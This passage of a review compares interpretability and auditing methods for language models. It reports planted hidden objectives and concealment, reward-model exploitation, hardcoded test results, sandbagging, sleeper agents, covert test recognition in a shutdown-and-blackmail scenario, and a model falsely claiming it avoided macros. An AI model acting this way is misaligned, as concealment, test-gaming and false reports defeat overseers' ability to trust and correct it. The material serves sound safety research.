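Nanda also said this experiment was only part of why he changed his mind. Several other attempts to use SAEs for practical tasks had failed, researchers had found faults such as absorption, and the few successes seemed contrived or were "just in the domain of discovery". He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them.

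Marks accepted much of this but thought that some of the failures counted against interpretability in general. He did not consider a linear probe to be interpretability if researchers used it only as a classifier and never examined its direction. On this view, if such a probe outperforms other methods, the task did not require understanding the model.

Another participant in the discussion questioned the use of human labels. Suppose the model has its own category that overlaps almost completely with what people call harmful. An SAE that found the model's category would score lower than a probe that had learned the human one, even though the model's category might better predict the model's behaviour. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE entries predict behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of whether a dictionary describes the network,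 and none of the detection benchmarks above includes it.

### Hypotheses about headlines and speeches

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs do well when the researcher is trying to discover an unknown concept. In the tasks that SAEs lose, someone specifies the concept in advance. This difference could reconcile the failures with continued interest in SAEs.

Their main example is HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). It starts with a large set of texts and an outcome for each, such as news headlines and how much engagement each received.

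1. Convert every text into an embedding, a vector that summarises the whole text, and fit an SAE to these vectors.
2. Select the dictionary entries that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe each selected entry.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protest receive more engagement. For speeches to the US Congress, where the outcome to be predicted was the speaker's party, one description was criticism of Congress for failing to act. The feature with that description fired on sentences as different as "There is no action whatsoever in this bill" and a saying about good men doing nothing.

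The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with selecting from the raw embedding without an SAE, asking a language model for hypotheses, topic models, and counting short phrases. HypotheSAEs produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used a related method to find differences between two language models. They found, for example, that the larger model was better at predicting archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would" in historical texts.

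Peng and colleagues also cite work on how a model adds 36 and 59. A close relative of the SAE revealed one feature for sums of roughly 40 and 50 and another for a final digit of 5, and the two combined to give 95. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "roughly 40 plus roughly 50". This is good evidence that such methods can find unexpected parts of a computation, but nobody tried a competing discovery method on the same problem, so it doesn't show how the methods compare.

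### Does the information argument explain the difference?

To explain why SAEs lose at detection, Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. The general principle is the data-processing inequality. If the dictionary strengths *f* are computed from the activation *x* alone, then for any label *y*

I(f; y) ≤ I(x; y)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. An encoder cannot add information about French that the activation lacked.

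This is true, but it only limits the best possible probe with unlimited data, whereas SAEs were meant to make the information easier to use with limited data. In the toy layer, the ideal dictionary loses no information and still helps when the labels are confounded. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such an advantage with scarce, unbalanced and noisy labels and didn't find one, which does count against SAEs. The inequality also applies to discovery, since no one can use a dictionary to discover a concept it failed to encode.

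Their argument about errors is stronger. If an entry for protest misses a third of the headlines about protest, a detector built on it is poor, but the entry can still suggest a hypothesis. A researcher can read its description, label new headlines independently and check whether protest predicts engagement. This check can rule out false hypotheses, but it can't reveal a concept that influences engagement and has no entry in the dictionary. Such missing concepts are a serious problem for someone using the method to find out what they have overlooked.

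HypotheSAEs uses a network's embeddings to study a set of texts, such as headlines or speeches, rather than the network itself. It can succeed even if its dictionary doesn't match what the network computes, so a dictionary that is very useful to social scientists could still be a poor guide to the model's reasoning.

When Peng and colleagues presented the argument at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they shortened the title to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, dropping the words "Not to Act on Known Concepts". The abstract now says that SAEs are useful for discovery "even if" they may be less effective on known concepts. This wording is consistent with the steering results obtained with better-chosen entries.

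### Retrieval instead of a dictionary

The case for discovery depends on how strong the competing methods were. The detection tests compared SAEs with well-tuned probes, prompting and fine-tuning, and several apparent advantages disappeared when researchers improved the baselines. The HypotheSAEs tests included a reasonable range of alternatives, including a version of the method without the SAE, but the same five people developed the method and wrote the position paper. Few outside groups had tried as hard to beat it. A contributor to the discussion of DeepMind's results also doubted that SAEs are better at suggesting hypotheses than methods that need fewer resources, particularly those that don't require access to a model's activations.

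Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, provide a more demanding baseline. They ask whether trained tools such as SAEs reveal anything a researcher couldn't get by searching the data used to train them. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations, each with its surrounding text, from about 3,900 documents. A language model agent then investigates a new activation without seeing the text it came from.

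1. The agent retrieves the stored activations most similar to the target and reads their texts.
2. It proposes a theme that the texts share, and averages the relevant activations to get a direction for it.
3. It removes that direction from the target and searches again with what is left.

Suppose the target in the toy layer is a French contract at (1.6, 0.8), and the agent first notices French and finds the direction u. Removing the target's component along u leaves (0, 0.8), which is closer in direction to contracts than to French prose, so the next search should bring up contracts. The agent would then have found both features without fitting a dictionary.

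Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP, an SAE and an activation oracle on 200 summaries of congressional bills and 200 Wikipedia passages. They averaged the activations over each passage and used each method to identify the passage's five main concepts. A language model then judged how much of the passage's content these concepts covered. HARP did best on both datasets, and the paper reports gains in coverage of 1.9 and 1.6 times over the trained methods.

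HARP did not do well on the bills at first because its documents contained too little legal text. The researchers then added a small set of legal documents that didn't overlap with the test. They present this as an advantage, since an SAE would need retraining to cover a new subject. But they could fix the problem only because they knew the test was about legislation. Someone looking for an unknown concept wouldn't know which documents were missing.

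The test also differs from HypotheSAEs in ways that disadvantage the SAE. Movva and colleagues fitted a new SAE to each dataset, while Balasubramanian and Feizi used one that others had already trained on general text. HARP could revise its ideas over many steps, but a fixed procedure ranked the SAE's entries and had a language model summarise the top ones. Testing an agent that could search SAE entries in the same way as HARP would show how much of HARP's lead comes from retrieval and how much from the agent.

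This task is also an imperfect test of discovery, because it measures whether a method can recover familiar concepts without being told them. Any reader could state the main subject of a bill, and half of the scores compared the answers with concepts that human annotators had written down. The task in HypotheSAEs was harder, because nobody knew beforehand which concepts would predict engagement.

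HARP also beat the SAE at detecting ten of the AxBench concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.892 against 0.704. For this task the agent wrote 25 sentences in contrasting pairs for each concept and took the difference in means, so the result largely repeats what AxBench had already found. In steering, HARP scored 0.20 and the SAE 0.02. Wu and colleagues had measured 0.140 for SAEs at the same layer of the same model, though with more concepts and a different judge, so the 0.02 may understate how well SAEs can steer.

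On another task, the model had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word or a closely related one 80 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for HARP, which needed only a single search, and 51 per cent for the SAE. Trained tools may therefore owe much of their success to patterns that can be looked up, but the oracle's lead suggests that training can still help.

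These results weaken but do not refute the claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery. A fair test would give HARP the headlines, a record of their engagement and the same budget as HypotheSAEs, then check both sets of hypotheses on new headlines.

### A known concept without labels that isolate it

Some problems fall between the two cases. A researcher may know which concept is causing trouble but have no examples that separate it from the concept of interest.

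This happened in the toy layer when every French example was a contract and every English example was prose, so the labels fit both features equally well. An SAE fitted to other, unlabelled text might already have separate entries for French and contract wording. A researcher could read their descriptions, switch off the contract entry and train the probe on what remains. The probe would then classify French prose and English contracts correctly, although neither combination appeared in the labelled examples. The missing information comes from the unlabelled text and from the researcher, who decides which entry is irrelevant.

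SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their work on sparse feature circuits, applies this idea to a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The biographies come from the Bias in Bios dataset, in which profession and gender are correlated. A person reads descriptions of the SAE entries that the classifier relies on and removes those about gender. Marks thinks the impressive part is removing gender's influence without labelled data that isolate it, rather than discovering that the classifier uses gender, which someone might well suspect anyway.

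Researchers later did well on the same task with a much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies instead of editing the network. This also requires no labels for gender, only a list of words such as "she" and "his". Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and says he is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated correlation. He maintains that interpretability could solve the underlying problem and that almost no other technique could.

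Marks's example of a harder case is a model that might report either the answer it believes or the answer it expects a person to believe. The two answers are the same whenever the person is right, and there is no list of words to delete. He estimates that only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated, and that most of the rest comes from cases like this one.

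Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often, since a team willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could instead put it into collecting better data. That is clearly possible for the biographies, because men and women work in both professions. It is harder for Marks's example, where the data would have to include questions that people answer wrongly and the researchers would have to know the right answers.

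## Finding behaviour that nobody specified

A researcher can at least describe Marks's hard case in advance. When a behaviour surprises everyone, nobody has collected examples of it or trained a probe to detect it. Predefined concepts limit discovery in this sense, since a probe for French will never find contracts. But researchers also notice unexpected behaviour by talking to a model, searching its training data or reading a probe's mistakes, so they may not need an unsupervised method to find it.

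### Rhymes, sums and unfamiliar names

Researchers have used unsupervised features to find unexpected steps in how a model produces ordinary answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt. The method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, first builds a replacement model by swapping the MLPs for transcoders that can write to several later layers. Each node is an active feature, and each edge estimates how much one feature contributes to another or to the output. If a feature has a strength of 2 and each unit of strength adds 0.3 to a second feature's input, the edge between them has a weight of 0.6. The researcher chooses the prompt but doesn't specify which features or edges will appear.

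One prompt was the "grab it" couplet that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave to Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, Haiku already represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit", although a model that writes one token at a time could leave the rhyme until the last word of the second line. When Haiku added 36 and 59, the features for rough size and for the last digit worked in parallel.

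An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so claims about the original model need to be tested on the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test for the rhyme, using a natural language autoencoder (NLA). They made the same rabbit-to-mouse edit as for Opus, but instead of steering, they replaced Haiku's activation at the line break with the edited version. Haiku then consistently produced "mouse", provided they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. Replacing the activation had no effect on Opus, so the evidence that the plan sits at that one point is stronger for Haiku.

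Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study why models invent facts about things they know nothing about. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each dictionary entry they then calculated

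separation = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

and the reverse for entries that respond to known entities. To find a general entry, they took each one's lowest score across the four types and chose the entry where this was highest. An entry that scored 0.9 for players but 0.1 for songs would lose to one that scored 0.6 for everything. The winning entry for unknown entities fired on a film called "20 Angry Men", and its counterpart fired on "12 Angry Men", which exists.

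Steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B confirmed the features' role. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse nearly every question about unknown entities, and in one example it also declined to say where LeBron James was born. Altering the weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly, although in one case the model made up a birth date for a fictitious player. Steering with random dictionary entries provided a comparison. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

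This is good evidence that the features influence refusal, but the concept they represent was not new. Ferrando and colleagues split the entities into known and unknown before they looked for matching features, so they could have trained a probe on the same labels. The more surprising results were that one feature worked for both players and songs, and that features from a dictionary trained on the base model controlled refusals that developers had added during chat training.

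### A hidden objective

An auditing game tests discovery more directly. One group trains a model to have a secret behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a well-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired its objective in two stages. It first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study claimed that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 biases. Some were harmless, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as giving answers lower scores for telling people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an investigator had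 to work out that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models, not just notice that it added chocolate to recipes.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. Access to the training data was crucial in this game and in later versions with automated investigators. Marks says that semantic search, which finds texts with a similar meaning to a query, turned out to be a good baseline. Someone who suspected that the reward models were involved could search for documents about them. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability tools was easier than he had realised.

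The automated versions raised a similar doubt about sparse autoencoders. Agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented study. The successful autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search the documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an investigator could find the objective without the data. They gave a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent an NLA and a sparse autoencoder, both trained only on generic text. According to Anthropic, agents with the NLA succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time, while agents without it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The sparse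 autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the quirks.

The NLA started as a copy of the model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned about the study, and its descriptions didn't come from an independent source. The test is still realistic, because an auditor of a real model could also start from a copy. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The NLA helped agents work out the cause of quirks more often, but it did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

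An investigator's expectations can get in the way even without labels or probes. Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the data. The invented study was in the pretraining data, but the agents seemed to assume that misalignment came from later training, so those that also had the later data mostly searched there.

### Questioning the model or reading its activations

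Testing investigative tools on one hidden objective isn't enough to rank them. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B covering 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

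A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always talk to the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. The table shows the average results for several additions to ordinary conversation.

| Addition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper writes many passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
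| A helper prompts the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper writes openings that the model's answers must continue | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods need no access to activations. Steering towards honesty did harm partly because the steered models produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then investigated.

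Internal tools helped with some models. Among those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with conversation alone to 46.9 per cent with an internal tool. One of these models was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about specific laws. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two methods in the table. Sparse autoencoders added little across the benchmark. With the stronger training against confession, internal tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

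These scores depend on the agent as well as the tool. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the autoencoder returned a feature for the format of competitive programming problems. A more capable investigator might have followed up this clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Agents also neglected useful ways of questioning the model. In two thirds of the runs where they had a tool for continuing plain text without a helper, they never used it.

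Petri's results suggest that predefined concepts can limit questioning too. Petri expands a list of starting scenarios into conversations, and its default list concentrates on opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Its transcripts raised the agent's success at identifying models that deferred to users' mistakes from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but lowered its success at finding an excessive concern for animal welfare from 60 runs to 37. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the models far fewer questions, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

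Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found questioning more effective. They trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions written in Base64, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model tried to guess each secret. When the researchers asked for the secret directly, the best methods made the model continue an opening such as "My secret is:" or write the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but not for the secret word.

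Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into likely next words, also improved the guesses in most settings. The same readings from the original model generally didn't help, so the useful information came from the training that gave the model its secret. The internal tools did less well on direct questions, perhaps because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret. In that case, its activations might contain no trace of it.

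But the guessing model was told what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it had only two options. This setup tests whether a method can fill in a missing value more than whether it can discover something nobody expected. Questioning doesn't always work either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which investigators who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

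### Comparing a model before and after training

A researcher who has a copy of the model from before a round of training can look for whatever changed, without first naming a concept. Researchers have used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared dictionary features before and after such training. They found features that corresponded to personas and could be used to control the misalignment.

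Researchers can narrow a large dictionary of features by comparing models and keeping only the features that changed. They can then test which of those features control the behaviour and which are side effects. Crosscoders can also compare models by identifying features that only one of them has.

A much simpler comparison can reveal what a model was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations:

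δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

They did this separately for each of the first five tokens, at the middle layer. In the toy layer, suppose that training on contracts adds 0.3v to the activation for any text. The activation for French prose moves from (1, 0) to (1.18, 0.24), and the one for English prose moves from (0, 0) to (0.18, 0.24). Both differences are (0.18, 0.24), which points along v even though neither text is a contract. The researchers interpreted such differences by converting them into words and steering the model with them. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and the steered model produced baking instructions.

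They then gave these clues to a GPT-5 agent investigating 33 fine-tuned models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training in 91 per cent of cases when it could ask each model and its original five questions, and in 82 per cent when it could ask none. An agent without the clues did so in 39 per cent of cases, even with 50 questions. This is much stronger evidence for internal tools than AuditBench provides, but the method requires the original model and training that shifted almost every activation. If training added 3v to the activations for one text in 10,000 and nothing to the rest, the average difference would be 0.0003v.

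Comparing outputs may work better for rare behaviour. Minder and colleagues cite a method that amplifies the difference between two models' logits. Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, and gives the undesirable one 1 per cent of the time before training and 2 per cent afterwards. Adding five times the change in logits to the new model's logits would raise the rate to about 41 per cent, so a researcher would soon see it. But a behaviour that both models share would not stand out.

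### Perturbing and sampling

When there is no earlier model for comparison, a researcher can disturb the model or sample from it repeatedly and see what varies. Cywiński and colleagues added random noise to the activations, hoping to disrupt whatever kept the model's secrets hidden. They also tried making the choice of words more random. Both methods were largely ineffective, though the less coherent text they produced occasionally contained a clue, such as a gender-specific emoji.

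Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, instead looked for structure in the ordinary variation between answers.

1. Generate 30 answers to the same prompt with some randomness.
2. Average the activations over each answer and find the two directions along which these averages vary most.
3. Steer the model both ways along each direction and have another language model name the difference.

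The directions were given names such as "formality" and "sarcasm". To check them, Mallavarapu and Gu asked people which stylistic controls they would want for each prompt. In the best model, 72.8 per cent of the directions matched something people had asked for. When the same analysis was applied to embeddings of the answers' text, only 38.4 per cent matched and it mostly found differences such as length, so using the activations helped. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3 per cent matched, because its answers varied more in structure than in style.

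The test rewards directions that people already had in mind and would count one that nobody had thought of as a mistake. The method is also unlikely to find rare behaviour, since a property must vary a lot across 30 answers to appear among the two largest directions. If a model does something in one answer out of a thousand, a sample of 30 has a 97 per cent chance of missing it.

### Why planted behaviours are imperfect evidence

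When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what a test should find, which they wouldn't in a real audit. But planting a behaviour may make it unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues think the traces they found are a form of overfitting. When all the training examples share a subject, the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted the models' activations and reset the activations along it to their original values. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text.

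Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad subject, but mixing sometimes also weakened the false beliefs the researchers were trying to implant. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Cywiński and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier draft of their work, where the models that knew a secret word or the user's gender had trained without unrelated conversations. Internal tools did unrealistically well on the secret word, so the researchers retrained both models with ten times as much unrelated data as secret data.

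AuditBench shows that the training procedure can matter a lot even when the planted behaviours are the same. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 per cent of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On the second group, no tool improved on just talking to the model by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, resembles one that became misaligned during normal development.

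Discovery can be harder in these games than in practice because the models may be trained to deny their quirks. Developers don't usually do this, so simply asking a model might reveal a natural quirk. The scoring can also penalise an agent for finding a real problem that was not the planted one, since Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

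Anthropic has also used NLAs on behaviour that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language of the reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

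This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples. The behaviour was already obvious, but the NLA helped them discover its cause. They argue that it's hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same idea using a supervised method. Someone who had seen the Russian reply might well have thought of training a probe for Russian, but would have had less reason to look for it before the mention of vodka.

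In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem and contributed more to the reply than the calculator's result did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A deception detector might have flagged the reply without explaining where the number came from.

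The most important findings concerned whether Opus recognised tests without saying so. A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. In one simulation, Opus learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail him and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but the NLA output described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

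To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model judge whether any of the NLA's descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus recognised a test in 16 per cent of cases where it could have done damage while writing code, although its responses never mentioned this. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1 per cent in real conversations on claude.ai.

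The researchers then checked whether the measure changed when it should. It generally fell when they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, though some of the differences were small. On six sets of tests, it rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it the other way. These checks make it unlikely that the descriptions were invented, but they don't show that the percentages are accurate. A response counted if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentioned a test. If the tokens were independent, 26 per cent of responses would count even if only about 0.6 per cent of descriptions mentioned a test.

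The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail simulation, Opus mentioned a test in its own words more often than the NLA detected one, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant sentence. The judge also counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise a programming benchmark's format without suspecting that anyone was testing its intentions, and only that suspicion would cast doubt on a safety test.

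These results combine discovery with a predefined concept. Nobody trained the NLA to detect tests, but the researchers knew what to look for in its descriptions. They acknowledge that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might also have worked. But when asked, the model might not answer honestly, or might only then work out that it had been in a test.

The same method produced a less expected result in Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had instructions to write a program without macros, but it used one and added a line saying it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading the grader, which did not appear in the model's visible output.

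### How far a broad label can reach

A supervised method can find an unexpected case if its concept is broad enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite linear probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to defect. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. The researchers needed examples of the general difference between harmful and harmless intentions, but not of the trigger or the planned misbehaviour. Such a probe could flag an action that nobody had predicted, though it wouldn't reveal what the trigger was or why the model responded to it. The behaviour was also planted, and deception probes have failed on new data, so a natural behaviour might not always be as easy to detect.

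Probes can also reveal unexpected patterns in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their probe for AI-written text responded to punctuation, which nobody had labelled. Marks thinks such results are a reason to give sparse autoencoders less credit, since a simpler method found the same fault. But he considers this use of a probe arguably interpretability too.

He attributed about 35 per cent of interpretability's value to unanticipated problems, in reply to researchers who, as he understood them, attributed nearly all of it to such problems. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. A model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested belongs with the known problems, where he sees most of the remaining value, because researchers named it long before they could label a single activation with what the model represented.

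Another contributor to the same discussion thought that researchers can already answer many questions about why a model does something by questioning it or using other methods that don't look inside it, but that this may change. So he still considered interpretability worth pursuing, as long as researchers compare it with strong alternatives and get excited only when it helps with problems those alternatives can't solve.
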